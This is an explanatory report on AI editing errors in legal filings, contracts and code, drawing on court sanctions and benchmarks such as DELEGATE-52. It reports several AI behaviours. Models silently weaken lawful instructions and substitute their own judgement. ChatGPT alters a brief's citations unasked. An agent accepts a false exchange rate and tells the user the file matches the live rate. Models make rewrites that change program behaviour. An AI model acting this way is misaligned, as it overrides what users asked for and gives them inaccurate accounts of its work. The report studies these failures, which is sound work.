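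Oakhurst agreed to pay 127 drivers $5 million, an average of about $39,000 each before any legal fees, Bloomberg Law reported in *Oakhurst Dairy’s $5M Settlement Driven by Grammar Rules* (2018). Maine has since rewritten the list. The current text, in the Maine Legislature's *Minimum Wage; Overtime Rate*, separates the activities with semicolons and ends with "packing for shipment; or distributing of", which makes distribution a separate exempt activity.

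No AI was involved, but people often ask AI tools for this kind of edit. A user might tell a model to apply a house style that omits the comma before the last item in a list. That would be harmless in most lists, but in one like Maine's it could change who gets overtime.

### A stylistic rewrite of one clause

Consider an invented contract for the supply of machines:

> 8.2 The Supplier shall repair each Defect within 10 Business Days after the Customer gives notice under clause 14.1. If the Supplier fails to do so, the Customer may terminate this Agreement.

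Someone asks a model to make the contract easier to read, and it produces this:

> 8.2 The Supplier will fix any fault within 10 days of hearing about it from the Customer. Failing this, the Agreement may be terminated.

The new version is shorter and friendlier, and a busy reader would probably take it to mean the same thing.

| Original | Rewrite | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| shall repair | will fix | Perhaps none, unless the contract uses "shall" for duties and "will" for plans |
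| Defect | fault | The definition of "Defect" no longer applies, so the parties can dispute what needs repair |
| 10 Business Days | 10 days | The deadline comes sooner |
| gives notice under clause 14.1 | hearing about it | A phone call may start the clock, even if clause 14.1 requires a letter |
| the Customer may terminate | may be terminated | The supplier can argue that it may also end the contract |

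Suppose the customer's letter arrives on a Monday and the supplier repairs the machine on Friday of the following week. Under the original clause, the deadline is the Monday after that, assuming there are no public holidays, so the repair is on time. Under the rewrite, the deadline is the day before the repair, Thursday, so the supplier is late and a customer who has found a cheaper machine elsewhere can end the contract.

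A judge might recover the original meaning by reading the clause alongside the rest of the contract, but only after a lawsuit. Catching the changes before signing is much cheaper. Lawyers do this with a redline, a copy that marks every difference between two versions, and it would show all five changes here. But if the model made five changes to each of 60 clauses, the redline would show 300, most of them probably harmless, and the lawyer would have to consider each one.

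### Invented citations

The best-documented AI errors in law involve the earlier decisions that lawyers cite to support their arguments. Language models sometimes invent decisions or attribute false quotations to real ones. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It also includes some rulings where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, but it leaves out mere accusations by the other side.

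The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI. It had 1,455 in mid-May. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded an earlier rise from 149 to 690 between June and December 2025. The database therefore grew by an average of just under three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in the summer of 2026.

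Better detection could explain some of this growth. eDiscovery Today doubts that it explains much, because few cases from 2023 and 2024 were discovered later. But judges and opposing lawyers may have started checking citations more carefully in new cases. Like the collection of coding-agent accidents, the database can't be used to calculate an error rate.

In a typical case before the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, a lawyer had used AI to draft most or all of a reply brief, had not checked the result, and was not forthcoming when the judges asked about it. They fined her $2,500. Some penalties are far larger. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) describes a federal order requiring a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record.

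When a model invents a case while drafting a new brief, the error is in new text, not in a text that was correct before the model changed it. Such errors are a good reason to check citations. But they provide little evidence about what happens when a model edits a correct contract, so they don't justify a ban on AI editing on their own.

### Filings that went wrong during editing

In at least one recent case, though, the false citations came from an edit. A Connecticut lawyer told the state's Supreme Court that he had done the legal research himself, written the drafts and checked their citations. He then pasted the drafts into ChatGPT. *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* (Read, 2026) reports that the lawyers involved said they had wanted help with duplicate passages, word limits and formatting. They did not notice that ChatGPT had also altered the legal arguments.

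Midwest Frontier AI's *Kosel Equity, LLC v. MacGregor* reports that the lawyers told the court the AI had "intuitively made changes to the brief". Lawyers facing sanctions have a reason to blame the software, but the court also noted that ChatGPT had added citations and altered existing ones without the lawyer's knowledge, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT вигадав судові рішення, а адвокат подав їх до суду* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Hartford Courant* report.

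In August 2026, the court ordered the lawyer to take six hours of legal education, and told him and his firm to donate $1,000 each to an organisation that trains lawyers to use AI. Yale law students who had joined the case on the other side had found the false citations. In a brief quoted by Government Technology, they argued that such citations especially harm people without lawyers, who may not have the time or resources to check them.

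The lawyer checked the citations before, rather than after, he let a model rewrite the text around them, and the model's over-editing had serious consequences. Comparing the citations in the two versions would have exposed the problem. A brief that cites 40 cases before a formatting edit should cite the same 40 afterwards, and a short program can list any that have appeared, disappeared or changed. The program wouldn't catch a change in an argument's meaning, so a careful reader would still need to check a redline.

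In the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a lawyer also used ChatGPT to "enhance" his briefs. According to the law library blog WisBlawg (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief turned out to be fabricated, though it isn't clear how many came from that edit. He had also run the brief through three other AI systems, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to catch errors, according to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. The appeals court fined him $10,000 and refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers apparently hadn't noticed the fabrications until the court raised them.

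### The missing contract cases

There appears to be no publicly documented dispute over a change that AI made to the wording of an existing contract, statute or regulation. The closest problem on record concerns new drafts. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026), citing Politico, explains that members of the US Congress have been sending the House's professional drafters large amounts of poor AI-written bill text, which the drafters have to review and rewrite before it can become law.

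It's possible that few such accidents have happened. Lawyers may check contracts carefully, and the other party's lawyers usually read the changes as well. But there are good reasons why accidents could stay hidden:

- Most business contracts are confidential, and a company that discovers a bad clause has little reason to announce it.
- Parties can settle privately, often on condition that neither discusses the terms.
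- A faulty clause may not matter until someone misses a deadline or wants to leave the contract. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so the oldest contracts edited with it are about four years old.
- A signed contract doesn't record who or what chose each word. If "may" should have been "shall", a court might call it a drafting error without learning that a model wrote it.

Charlotin's database would probably miss these cases too, because it tracks invented material in legal proceedings. An invented citation is comparatively easy to prove, since anyone can look for the case and fail to find it. Proving that an edit changed an obligation requires evidence of what the parties originally agreed, because the new wording still reads plausibly. As with deleted files and wrong settings, the errors that leave the clearest evidence probably make up most of the record. The lack of contract cases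 is therefore weak evidence that AI editing is safe, and no evidence that it is dangerous.

### Tests on contracts

Because there are so few incidents to study, tests of models matter more. Most recent tests measure how well models understand or draft contracts, which is only indirect evidence of whether they preserve existing wording.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one clause in each of 119 recent contracts and tested whether six language models could identify what was missing. The models chose the correct answer 87% of the time, with individual scores between 84% and 92%. All six were right on 87 of the 119 contracts. Neither the length of the contract nor the position of the hidden clause affected accuracy.

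The models were correct 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual default, compared with 87% overall, so they must have done worse when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Parties negotiate an unusual clause because the standard one doesn't suit them, and a model that favors standard wording might "correct" the exception during editing. The study did not test this, and a model that can see the clause has much more information than one that has to guess it. The researchers also used AI models to help build the larger test, although they fixed its design in advance.

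XLaw-JP-27B, a small open model for Japanese law, did much better at drafting contracts than at reviewing them. Its developers tested it in October 2026 on model contracts with official commentary (*XLaw-JP-27B*, 2026). When it wrote a whole contract from a term sheet, a list of what the parties have agreed, it scored 0.829 out of 1 for implementing the terms consistently. In the review task, it received a single clause from the other side and had to identify risks to the client, suggest points to negotiate and revise the clause. It covered only 24% of the points in the commentary.

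Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, covered 47.8% of the commentary's points, even though it was also the grader. The two tasks use different scales, so their scores are only roughly comparable, and a model could also raise sensible points that the commentary leaves out. But a lawyer supervised the committee that wrote the commentary, and a reviser who misses about half of its points may weaken a clause without realising what it was meant to prevent.

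Small numerical changes are another difficulty. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) presents a system that assesses proposed changes to contracts and suggests better wording. Its developers acknowledge that it struggles with subtle changes of meaning, such as a larger budget or a different milestone date, which are among the changes that matter most to a client. The system uses old models, and a current one would probably do better. Its developers also send some of the difficult cases, changes that depend on the particular supplier, to legal experts.

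*ContractEval* (2025) tests whether models can find clauses in commercial contracts that carry particular legal risks. One of its measures is how often a model wrongly reports that a contract has no relevant clause. Commercial models led overall, though the best open ones were catching up. The benchmark tests reading, not editing, so a model could do well on it and still change clauses it wasn't asked to edit.

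Before letting AI edit a contract, a lawyer would want to know how often a model that correctly revises clause 8 also alters clause 12. To test this well, researchers would request one specific change in each contract and count every other change that affects someone's rights. They would also give junior lawyers the same task for comparison.

### What courts, law firms and drafting offices allow

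Courts mostly allow lawyers to use AI but require them to check the result. Connecticut's rule, in force since June 2026, requires independent verification when AI is used "in the creation or editing of any document filed with the court", according to the text quoted by Chambers and Partners. Lawyers and people representing themselves must check every citation, legal authority and piece of evidence that an AI tool produces, according to *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, from the legal news service Mealey's. A serious breach could end a party's case.

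Florida now similarly requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Rules can differ even within one city. *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (the law firm Greenberg Traurig, 2025) describes one rule that requires a certification and lets the court strike filings that don't comply. The federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan tells lawyers to review and verify computer-generated content but doesn't prohibit AI or require lawyers to disclose using it.

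Outright bans are easier to find inside judges' own offices. Steele (2026) reports in *'Read The Cases'* that a federal judge in Connecticut does not let his law clerks use generative AI for anything involving legal research, and his interns may not use it at all. He told lawyers to be careful with AI output, but he sets stricter limits for the people who help him write decisions, and a mistake in a decision could affect both parties.

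Ethics guidance from American bar bodies mostly applies lawyers' existing duties to AI use, including competence, confidentiality, supervision of staff and honesty towards the court. A lawyer may therefore have to keep a client's contract away from a particular AI service to protect confidentiality, however well the service edits. This restriction is closer to a developer's ban on AI reading a password file than to a ban on AI editing.

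The Australian Government Solicitor (AGS, 2024) permits generative AI, but when its lawyers rely on the output, they must record the tool, the question, the answer and the date. These records could later show whether a disputed word came from a model, which isn't clear from a signed contract alone, but they can't prevent a bad edit.

Some lawyers set stricter limits on their own AI use after it causes errors. One Connecticut litigator vowed to stop using generative AI in his practice permanently after AI errors appeared in two of his filings, according to Law360's *Conn. Atty Sanctioned For Another Case Of AI Misuse*. He made the promise while facing sanctions, and a judge counted it in his favor.

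Offices that draft laws seem to use AI mainly to check or explain legal text, while people keep control of the binding wording. In *Cabinet Office* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, UK minister Nick Thomas-Symonds said that officials who draft legislation most commonly use AI to check, critique and question drafts. Apolitical reports that New Zealand's drafting office tested a model on writing explanatory notes, which describe each clause of a bill in plainer terms, and had a drafter review the results.

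This arrangement may be temporary. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel also says in its *AI Transparency Statement* (2026) that it is trialling AI, and the UK government is still looking for ways to improve drafting. But the arrangement suits the work well, because a wrong word in the final version can bind people for decades, whereas a wrong comment on a draft wastes a few minutes.

### The case for checking instead of banning

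Many lawyers think a ban on AI would be a mistake. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026), a New York judge's article for lawyers and fellow judges, compares generative AI to online legal research, which also had many critics decades ago. Recent surveys suggest that most lawyers already use AI, often for contract review or first drafts. If lawyers check the results properly, a ban would cost clients money without making anyone safer.

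The court in *Noland* similarly required lawyers to read and verify every citation personally, whether it came from AI or "any other source", according to AM 1380 The Answer's *CA court hits lawyer with $10K fine for AI citations, issues warning*. An advantage of this rule is that it also covers human mistakes. A careless colleague can misquote a case, and legislators made Maine's overtime law confusing in 1965 without AI. The rule also doesn't depend on how good current models are, so courts won't have to rewrite it whenever models improve.

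Verification is easiest when each item has a clear answer. A lawyer can look up a citation, read the decision and confirm the quotation. An edited contract is harder to check because any word could have changed, and the most damaging change may look like an improvement. A redline shows which words changed, but a reviewer still has to know why the original said "Business Days" to judge whether changing it does harm.

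Checking AI text can also take more time than the AI saves. According to TaxProf Blog, House drafters may need longer to repair AI-written bills than to write them from scratch. Members of Congress who send the drafts may still find AI convenient, since the drafters do the checking.

People also skip checks. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that a judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 over briefs written with AI. One had used ChatGPT, and the other three had signed the documents without checking them. A verification rule made the lawyers accountable afterwards but did not stop the errors from reaching the court.

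For most legal work, checking AI edits still seems a better general rule than banning them, provided that the lawyer checks after the last AI edit and can see every change. A narrower ban on direct AI edits makes sense for wording the parties have already agreed on. A firm could let a model draft freely during negotiations, then lock the definitions and settled clauses so that the model can only suggest changes to them. The firm would keep most of the time saved on drafting, and the final redline would be short enough for someone to read.

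## Experiments on how models damage and over-edit what they are given

Experiments can provide error rates, which incident reports and court cases can't, because the researchers know how many edits they requested and what the results should have been. Two experiments from 2026 bear most directly on whether models do worse on the files and texts that people keep off limits. One measures how much of a document remains intact after a long series of edits, and the other measures how much a model changes when a tiny change would be enough.

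### How DELEGATE-52 works

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a test of delegated editing. It has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including Python programming, accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, 5 to 10 possible editing tasks and some related files that the model doesn't need. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the units of text that models read), equivalent to about 1,500 to 3,750 words of English.

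Grading thousands of edited documents would normally require experts to write the correct version of each one. The researchers avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse:

1. The model receives the document and an instruction, such as converting all the amounts to euros.
2. In a new session, the model receives the edited document and the opposite instruction.
3. A program compares the result with the original. If the model made no mistakes, the two have the same meaning.
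4. The next pair of edits starts from that result, including any damage.

Ten of these round trips make 20 edits. The model can't simply undo its work, because it starts each session with no memory of the previous one. When an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of the sections, the instructions require the model to save that information in a separate file.

Each field has its own scoring program. The one for recipes scores ingredients, steps and tips separately, and they count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the total. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score considerably, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g has no effect. A score of 75% therefore means that the program found about three-quarters of the document's content intact, not that a quarter of the words are wrong.

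A model could earn a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits, and it classified 93.8% of them as at least partial attempts at the task. About one edit in six was only partial. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate the models' performance.

Badly written instructions could make good models look bad. The researchers tested two models on all 2,125 editing tasks, then repaired or deleted tasks whose instructions or scoring program seemed faulty. They relied partly on an AI model to identify these tasks, so some faulty ones may remain.

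### How a ledger loses a payment

One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. In one task, the model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. In the inverse task, it merges those files back into a single ledger in date order. The environment also includes a chart of accounts, the organisation's expense reimbursement policy and three other documents.

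Suppose, with invented figures, that the ledger has 100 transactions. While splitting it, the model leaves out a $60 payment for pizza, files a laptop under travel and copies a $600 payment as $660. The next session receives only the split files, so the model can't detect these mistakes. It merges the 99 remaining transactions in perfect date order, and the resulting ledger looks correct.

Accounting software might not catch the errors either. It typically checks that the two sides of each transaction balance, and they would still balance if the model had written $660 on both. The treasurer might find the errors only when the ledger didn't match the bank statement. Meanwhile, the next edit would start from the damaged ledger, and no later edit could bring back the pizza payment.

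A much simpler check would have worked for this task. Splitting and merging shouldn't change the number of transactions or the total in any account, so comparing those figures before and after would have revealed all three mistakes, though many other edits have no such totals to compare.

### How much survived

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table covers seven of them and shows how much of the original each preserved on average, and how many of its runs included at least one large failure, meaning a round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

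| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% | 74.4% | 66.1% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

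A small loss on each round trip is enough to produce these totals. Opus 4.6 would reach its final score of 73.1% if it kept about 96.9% of the document on each of the ten round trips. The equivalent figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 97.9%. A user who checked one round trip and found 97% of the document intact might be satisfied with it.

The average is misleading, though, because models usually preserve nearly everything but occasionally do serious damage in a single round trip. These large failures account for 81% of GPT 5.4's losses and 86% of Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

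Imagine that Opus 4.6 edits 100 documents. About 50 of them would get through all 20 edits without a large failure. The other 50 would suffer at least one, and large failures would cost them about 54 points each on average. Smaller errors would take only about 4 points from the average document. (These losses add up to slightly more than the final drop in the score, because some scores recovered a little along the way.)

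Someone who delegates a single document may therefore get it back nearly intact or badly damaged, and will probably not see the average result. The first few edits give little warning of whether the document will be badly damaged. After two edits, 86% of Opus 4.6's runs had no large failure. A short trial can also mislead someone choosing between models, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

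Because of this pattern, a check that caught only the large failures and restored the previous version each time could prevent most of the measured damage. But the scoring programs took a lot of work to build for each field, and asking a model whether two versions mean the same thing was a poor substitute. When the two versions were of similar length, GPT 5.4's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores. Models tended to rate damaged documents too highly, because a damaged document can still look much like the original.

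### Missing content and wrong content

The kind of damage also changed as models improved. To separate deletion from corruption, Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as the transactions in a ledger, before and after a round trip. If 95 of 100 transactions remain and the score is 80%, they attribute 5 points of the loss to deletion and the other 15 to corruption.

Deletion caused 70–73% of the losses for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method can miss deletions, because a model that drops one transaction and invents another leaves the count unchanged. But a separate analysis that labelled individual failures also found that Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of deletions, at 28%.

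Stronger models do less damage overall, but a larger share of that damage is hard to see. A reader may notice a missing section because it leaves a gap and shortens the document, but a wrong amount looks like any other amount and doesn't change the length. Better models could therefore make fewer errors while reviewers miss a larger share of them.

### Which files and texts suffer most

Python was the safest field, with 17 of the 19 models preserving Python files almost perfectly through all 20 edits. Laban and colleagues called a model "ready" for a field if it kept at least 98% of the content to the end, and Python was the only field in which most models were ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in only 11 of the 52 fields. More than 80% of the combinations of model and field ended with a score of 80% or lower.

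Models also did relatively well with database schemas, which describe how a database is structured, and with highly repetitive formats such as records of molecules and chess games. They did worse with recipes, fiction, earnings statements, music notation, transit data and textile patterns. The researchers also compared five broad categories, using single round trips by GPT 5.2.

| Category | Examples | Kept after one round trip |
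|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | Satellite data | 97.3% |
| Code and configuration | Python, Docker files, Makefiles, database schemas, spreadsheets | 95.6% |
| Creative and media | Playlists | 94.4% |
| Structured records | Accounting ledgers | 91.5% |
| Everyday | Calendars | 89.9% |

Of these examples, Docker files and Makefiles are the closest to the configuration that developers protect. A Docker file lists the steps for packaging a program with everything it needs to run, and a Makefile lists the commands that build a program. Laban and colleagues put both in the category that came second, where GPT 5.2 lost 4.4% of the content in one round trip, less than half of what it lost in everyday documents.

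The category average probably overstates how well models handle configuration, because it includes Python. If Python scored close to 100%, the other formats must have averaged less than 95.6%. A developer who lets an agent edit Python but not a Docker file may therefore be right that the agent makes more mistakes in the Docker file. But the agent also makes more mistakes in almost everything else it could edit than it does in Python.

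The type of document did not have an especially strong influence on how much of its content survived. Documents with more repetition kept more and those with more ordinary prose kept less, but both effects were small (about a quarter of a standard deviation). The instruction also mattered, with GPT 5.2 keeping 94.0% of the content when a task involved one kind of operation, such as sorting, and 82.6% when it involved five. Tasks that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting and merging, tended to go worse than those that changed individual passages.

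### What the scores imply for configuration and contracts

Written no-go rules show little sign of being based on how often models make mistakes. If they were, they would guard ledgers and calendars more closely than configuration, but they concentrate on secrets, infrastructure, tests and database structure. Database schemas are among the files that models edit most accurately in DELEGATE-52, yet GitHub advises that agents should ask before changing one, probably because a mistake there can damage live data, as with the renamed `Users` table described earlier.

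To the extent that models edit configuration accurately, a ban on AI edits to it has to be justified by the consequences of an error. The earlier delegation calculation showed that this is a good justification. It also means that a better score on DELEGATE-52 wouldn't be enough reason to lift the ban.

The scores are also limited for fragile artifacts because they measure how much of a document is wrong, not how much the error matters. For example, a model might change one time limit from "30s" to "30ms" in a configuration file with 50 settings. If the scoring program weighted each setting equally, the file would score 98% and the model would count as ready, even if the new limit took down the whole service. A 50-song playlist with one wrong song would get the same score.

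The tasks also differ from everyday configuration work, because Laban and colleagues deliberately chose edits that transform much of the document, whereas a developer is more likely to ask for one new value. A model that loses 4% of a Docker file while reorganising it may do no damage when it changes a single version number, so the 4% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary configuration edits go wrong.

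Contracts and prompts fit the design of DELEGATE-52 badly, and the researchers discuss no results for either. They looked for file formats specific to a profession, not generic office documents, and they needed edits that a model could reverse exactly. A request to make a contract easier to read has no exact inverse, because many wordings could lead to the same simplified clause. DELEGATE-52 therefore can't test rewrites like the one that turned "10 Business Days" into "10 days" in the earlier example. Models did do worse on natural language, which gives some reason for caution with contracts, but recipes and fiction are very different from contracts.

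### Longer documents and irrelevant files

To test the effect of length, the researchers made six versions of one document from each of the five categories, ranging from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. GPT 5.4 then performed the same edits on every version.

| Length in tokens | Kept after 2 edits | Kept after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 89.9% |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 79.0% |
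| 6,000 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 59.9% |

After two edits, the 6,000-token documents scored as well as the shortest ones, but after 20 they had lost more than three times as much. Each score averages only five documents, so small differences between rows may be due to chance, but the trend after 20 edits is clear. The longest version is about 7,500 words, and many commercial contracts are longer.

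Irrelevant files also lowered scores. When Laban and colleagues removed the extra documents from each environment, GPT 5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%, though the gain after the first two edits was only 0.4 points. A user can act on both findings by giving the model only the file it needs, or only the relevant section of a long one.

In a smaller test with one environment per field, GPT 5.4 kept about 87% of the content when it repeated the same pair of edits ten times, but 67% when it worked through different edits. Having a model produce the same weekly report from a spreadsheet may therefore be safer than having it handle whatever a team asks for.

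### Why tools didn't help

In the main test, the model had no tools and had to write out the edited documents in full, so it could miscopy any line, including lines it had no reason to change. When the researchers gave four GPT models tools, all four did worse, by an average of 6 points after 20 edits, even though an agent should in principle avoid miscopying by changing only the relevant passage. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without them.

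The tools may be the reason. The agents could read, delete and overwrite whole files and run Python programs, but they had no simple command for replacing one passage. GPT 5.4 wrote out the whole file itself in about half of its editing steps and used code in most of the others. Using tools also meant reading at least twice as much text, which tends to make models less accurate. Coding agents on the market usually have a command for editing a chosen passage, so this experiment is weak evidence of how they would perform.

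Replacing a whole file can cause damage even if the model copies every word correctly. *RevGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to change a paper's title. After the agent reads the file, a co-author revises one of the sections. The agent then saves its own copy with the new title, which erases the co-author's revision. The paper still compiles and has the right title, so nothing signals a problem. *RevGuard* proposes tying permission to edit to a particular version of the document, a safeguard that works however accurate the model is.

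Other editing systems already limit how much the model writes. *LEDGER* (2026) tests a system for editing documents of up to 100,000 tokens. Even the ordinary method it compares against lets the model read the whole document but change only the relevant section.

### Microsoft's clarification

The DELEGATE-52 paper attracted enough attention that its Microsoft researchers published a follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The follow-up describes the benchmark as a stress test of long delegated work with little human checking. It adds that the tool setup was simplified, and that production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps, specialised tools and human oversight. The benchmark also didn't measure whether users would have been satisfied with the edits.

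These points are reasonable, and the paper had already described its tool setup as basic. But the note doesn't measure how much any production system reduces the damage, and Microsoft sells such systems. It also doesn't change the original findings, including average losses of roughly 19–34% for strong models and less than 1% for Python. A user who pastes a ledger into an ordinary chat window, asks for one edit after another and never checks the result is working much as the experiment assumed.

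Neither publication includes results for people on the same tasks, so the experiments show that models damage documents but not that a person would damage them less. Someone who had to split a ledger into a dozen files by hand, merge them again and repeat this kind of work ten times would surely make mistakes too.

### Newer models and other kinds of error

These scores date from April 2026, and nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 results for the models released since. Scores had been rising fast until then, from 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5% for a version of GPT 5.4 released 16 months later. Current models would probably do considerably better than GPT 5.4, though it is hard to say how close they would come to 98%.

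Tests of newer models have found other problems that more accurate copying wouldn't necessarily fix. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. AlShikh counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models, including GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%, averaged 5.8%.

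The problem was worst in legal work, where the two Claude models silently changed the request in 70.8% of cases and the other models did so in 19.9%. AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, and in about three-quarters of them the model's reply acknowledged that it had substituted its own judgement, so those changes apparently didn't come from misreading the request. The rates depend heavily on which requests the test included, so Opus 5.5's 43% rate can't be applied to everything it drafts. The models were also writing new text rather than editing an existing document. Still, a lawyer who needs exact wording has reason to check even a capable model's draft against the agreed terms.

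A model can also edit a file flawlessly and still put the wrong value in it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond when someone falsely claims that correct work is wrong. In one case, a configuration file contained the approved dollar-to-euro rate, 0.92. A user pasted in a line, supposedly from the company's treasury, that gave the rate as 0.88.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed the job to a second agent, which changed the rate and checked that it had saved correctly. The first agent then confirmed that nothing else in the file had changed and told the user that the file now matched the live treasury rate. Neither agent checked whether the new rate was genuine. At the wrong rate, a $100,000 invoice would come to €88,000 instead of €92,000. Grok 4.5 also accepted the false claim, but its run ended before the file changed. Across the whole test, GPT-5.6 Sol made damaging corrections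 of this kind in about 35% of runs.

This case is closer to what developers fear about configuration than a miscopied ledger is. The format was valid, the change was as small as possible, and a reviewer who looked only at the diff would have seen exactly the edit the user requested.

### When a one-line fix becomes 60 lines

DELEGATE-52 mainly shows what models lose. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) uses 400 small programming tasks to measure the opposite problem, over-editing.

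The researchers started with short, working Python functions, averaging about 10 lines, and introduced one or two small bugs into each. A bug might replace "less than" with "less than or equal to" or reverse the order of a sort. They kept only the functions that then failed their tests. Because they had inserted the bugs themselves, they knew that the smallest possible repair was to undo their own changes. In half of the tasks, this meant changing a single token, meaning here a unit of code such as a name, a number or an operator. None required changes to more than two lines.

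The main measure is the excess edit:

excess edit = share of the code the model changed − share the smallest repair changes

If one token in a 100-token function is wrong, the smallest repair changes 0.01 of the code. A model that fixes the bug but changes 20 tokens has changed 0.20 of the code, so its excess edit is 0.19. The researchers counted only repairs that passed the tests, so a model couldn't get a good score by leaving the bug in place.

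In one task, a function contained an off-by-one error, in which a program counts one item too many or too few. Changing one line fixed it, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks, data type conversions and code for handling missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models, and those that reliably fixed it typically added between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model.

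Some of those extra checks might be useful in a real program. To test whether large edits were unnecessary, Zhu and colleagues examined 100 successful repairs with a high excess. Among those they could classify, 82% contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. In a separate test, three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs without knowing which model had written them. They almost always found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review.

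Over-editing can also change what a program does. The researchers analysed 530 of the largest successful rewrites from five leading models:

- 64% added broad checks or fallbacks.
- 63% solved the whole problem again instead of repairing the existing solution.
- 35% changed the function's outputs or its effects on other data.
- 24% added features, such as charts.

A single rewrite could fall into several groups. The third group is the most worrying because its repairs passed every test but slightly changed how the function behaved. Another part of the program may depend on the old behaviour, and the user didn't ask to change it. An AI model devised the groups and applied the labels, though five other models applied them consistently.

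More capable models didn't reliably over-edit less. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, fixed 82% of the bugs but had an average excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. In one family of open models, the excess was 0.108 for the second-largest model and 0.127 for the largest. Longer reasoning reduced over-editing in some models and increased it in others. Of the error types the researchers highlighted, models most often fixed errors in selecting part of a list, but they also over-edited these the most, so the biggest rewrites didn't come from the hardest bugs.

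### Asking for smaller edits

The study's basic request was to "fix and complete" the function, and the word "complete" may have encouraged some models to add things. In a second version, the researchers added an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". They tried both versions with 50 combinations of model and settings.

The excess fell in all 50, with the average dropping by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. Added complexity, such as extra branches and nested conditions, fell by 27%. The instruction also raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 improved the most, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Opus 4.7 had little room to improve.

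One sentence from the user can evidently get models to make smaller edits than they do by default, but two-thirds of the average excess remained. The study doesn't show whether a similar sentence would have stopped ChatGPT from altering the citations in the Connecticut lawyer's brief, since a legal brief is a very different kind of text.

### Training models to leave things alone

A user has to remember to add that sentence, so Zhu and colleagues also tried to train the habit into Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They compared several methods on functions containing kinds of bugs the model hadn't seen in training.

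| Training method | Bugs fixed, familiar kinds | Bugs fixed, new kinds | Excess edit, new kinds | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 32.6% |
| Supervised training | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training taught the model to imitate examples of minimal repairs, but the model overfit. It became excellent at reversing the kinds of bug in those examples but fixed fewer than half of the new ones, and its general coding ability fell sharply. It made very few unnecessary edits on new bugs, but that measure counts only the repairs that worked, so it doesn't make up for the failures. Preference training, which showed the model pairs of working repairs and taught it to favor the smaller one, had better results.

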